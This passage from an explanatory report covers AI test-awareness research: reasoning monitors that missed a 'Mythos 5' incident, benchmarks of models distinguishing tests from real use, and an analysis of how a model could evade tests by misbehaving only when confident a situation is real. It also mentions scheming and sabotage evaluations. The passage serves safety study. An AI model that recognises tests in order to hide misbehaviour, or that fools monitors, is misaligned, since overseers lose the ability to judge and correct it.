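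The company also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too relied on the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. The missed incident illustrates the problem with training a monitor on its own labels, since a monitor that relies on a model's mistaken account of its situation will label harmful actions as harmless.

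### Whether models can recognise a test

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Several groups have tried to measure how well models do this.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison. It collected 413 records of models being tested and 333 records of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered several questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models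 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Li and colleagues identified two problems with its method. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same questions, although questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. They also ignored that some models' records look more like real use than others', regardless of the judge. Which model wrote a record accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the judges' scores.

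These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not do so unprompted while it is working. Researchers can look for signs of unprompted recognition in a model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a method that translates this activity into text and found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models whose internals are open to outside researchers and found that all of them represent tests and real use differently in at least some of their layers, though a model can represent a difference without acting on it.

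Test recognition can also complicate attempts to make models safer. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced hidden misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

#### How good recognition would have to be

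A score of 0.89, though far from perfect, does not show whether tests would catch a system that was trying to avoid them. Such a system could wait to misbehave until it considers a situation almost certainly real. If it wrongly puts 2 percent of tests in this category, 100 independent tests have an 87 percent chance of catching it. If it makes this mistake in only one test in 1,000, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The benchmark's score is an average over all pairs of records, so it is a poor measure of how often these rare, confident mistakes occur.

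Testers can also make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated work that the tested models could not reliably tell from real deployment. In later tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research on its own initiative. The institute considered this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the tests.

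### The missing experiment

UK AISI has acknowledged that its method is also limited because a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of succeeding. Even a realistic test may not give such a model a good enough chance.

None of these experiments tests what a system does when a takeover would succeed. Nearly all of them measure the failure rate on safe inputs (a in the earlier notation) and how it changes with surroundings, training or information. The incidents with Mythos 5 came closest to dangerous inputs, because the model could affect real people, but it could not stop anyone from ending the exercise, reading its reasoning or running the scenario again. Anthropic found no evidence in its own incidents that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with one another or tried to escape oversight. The models were trying to solve the exercise they had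 been given, and taking control of anything larger would not have helped.
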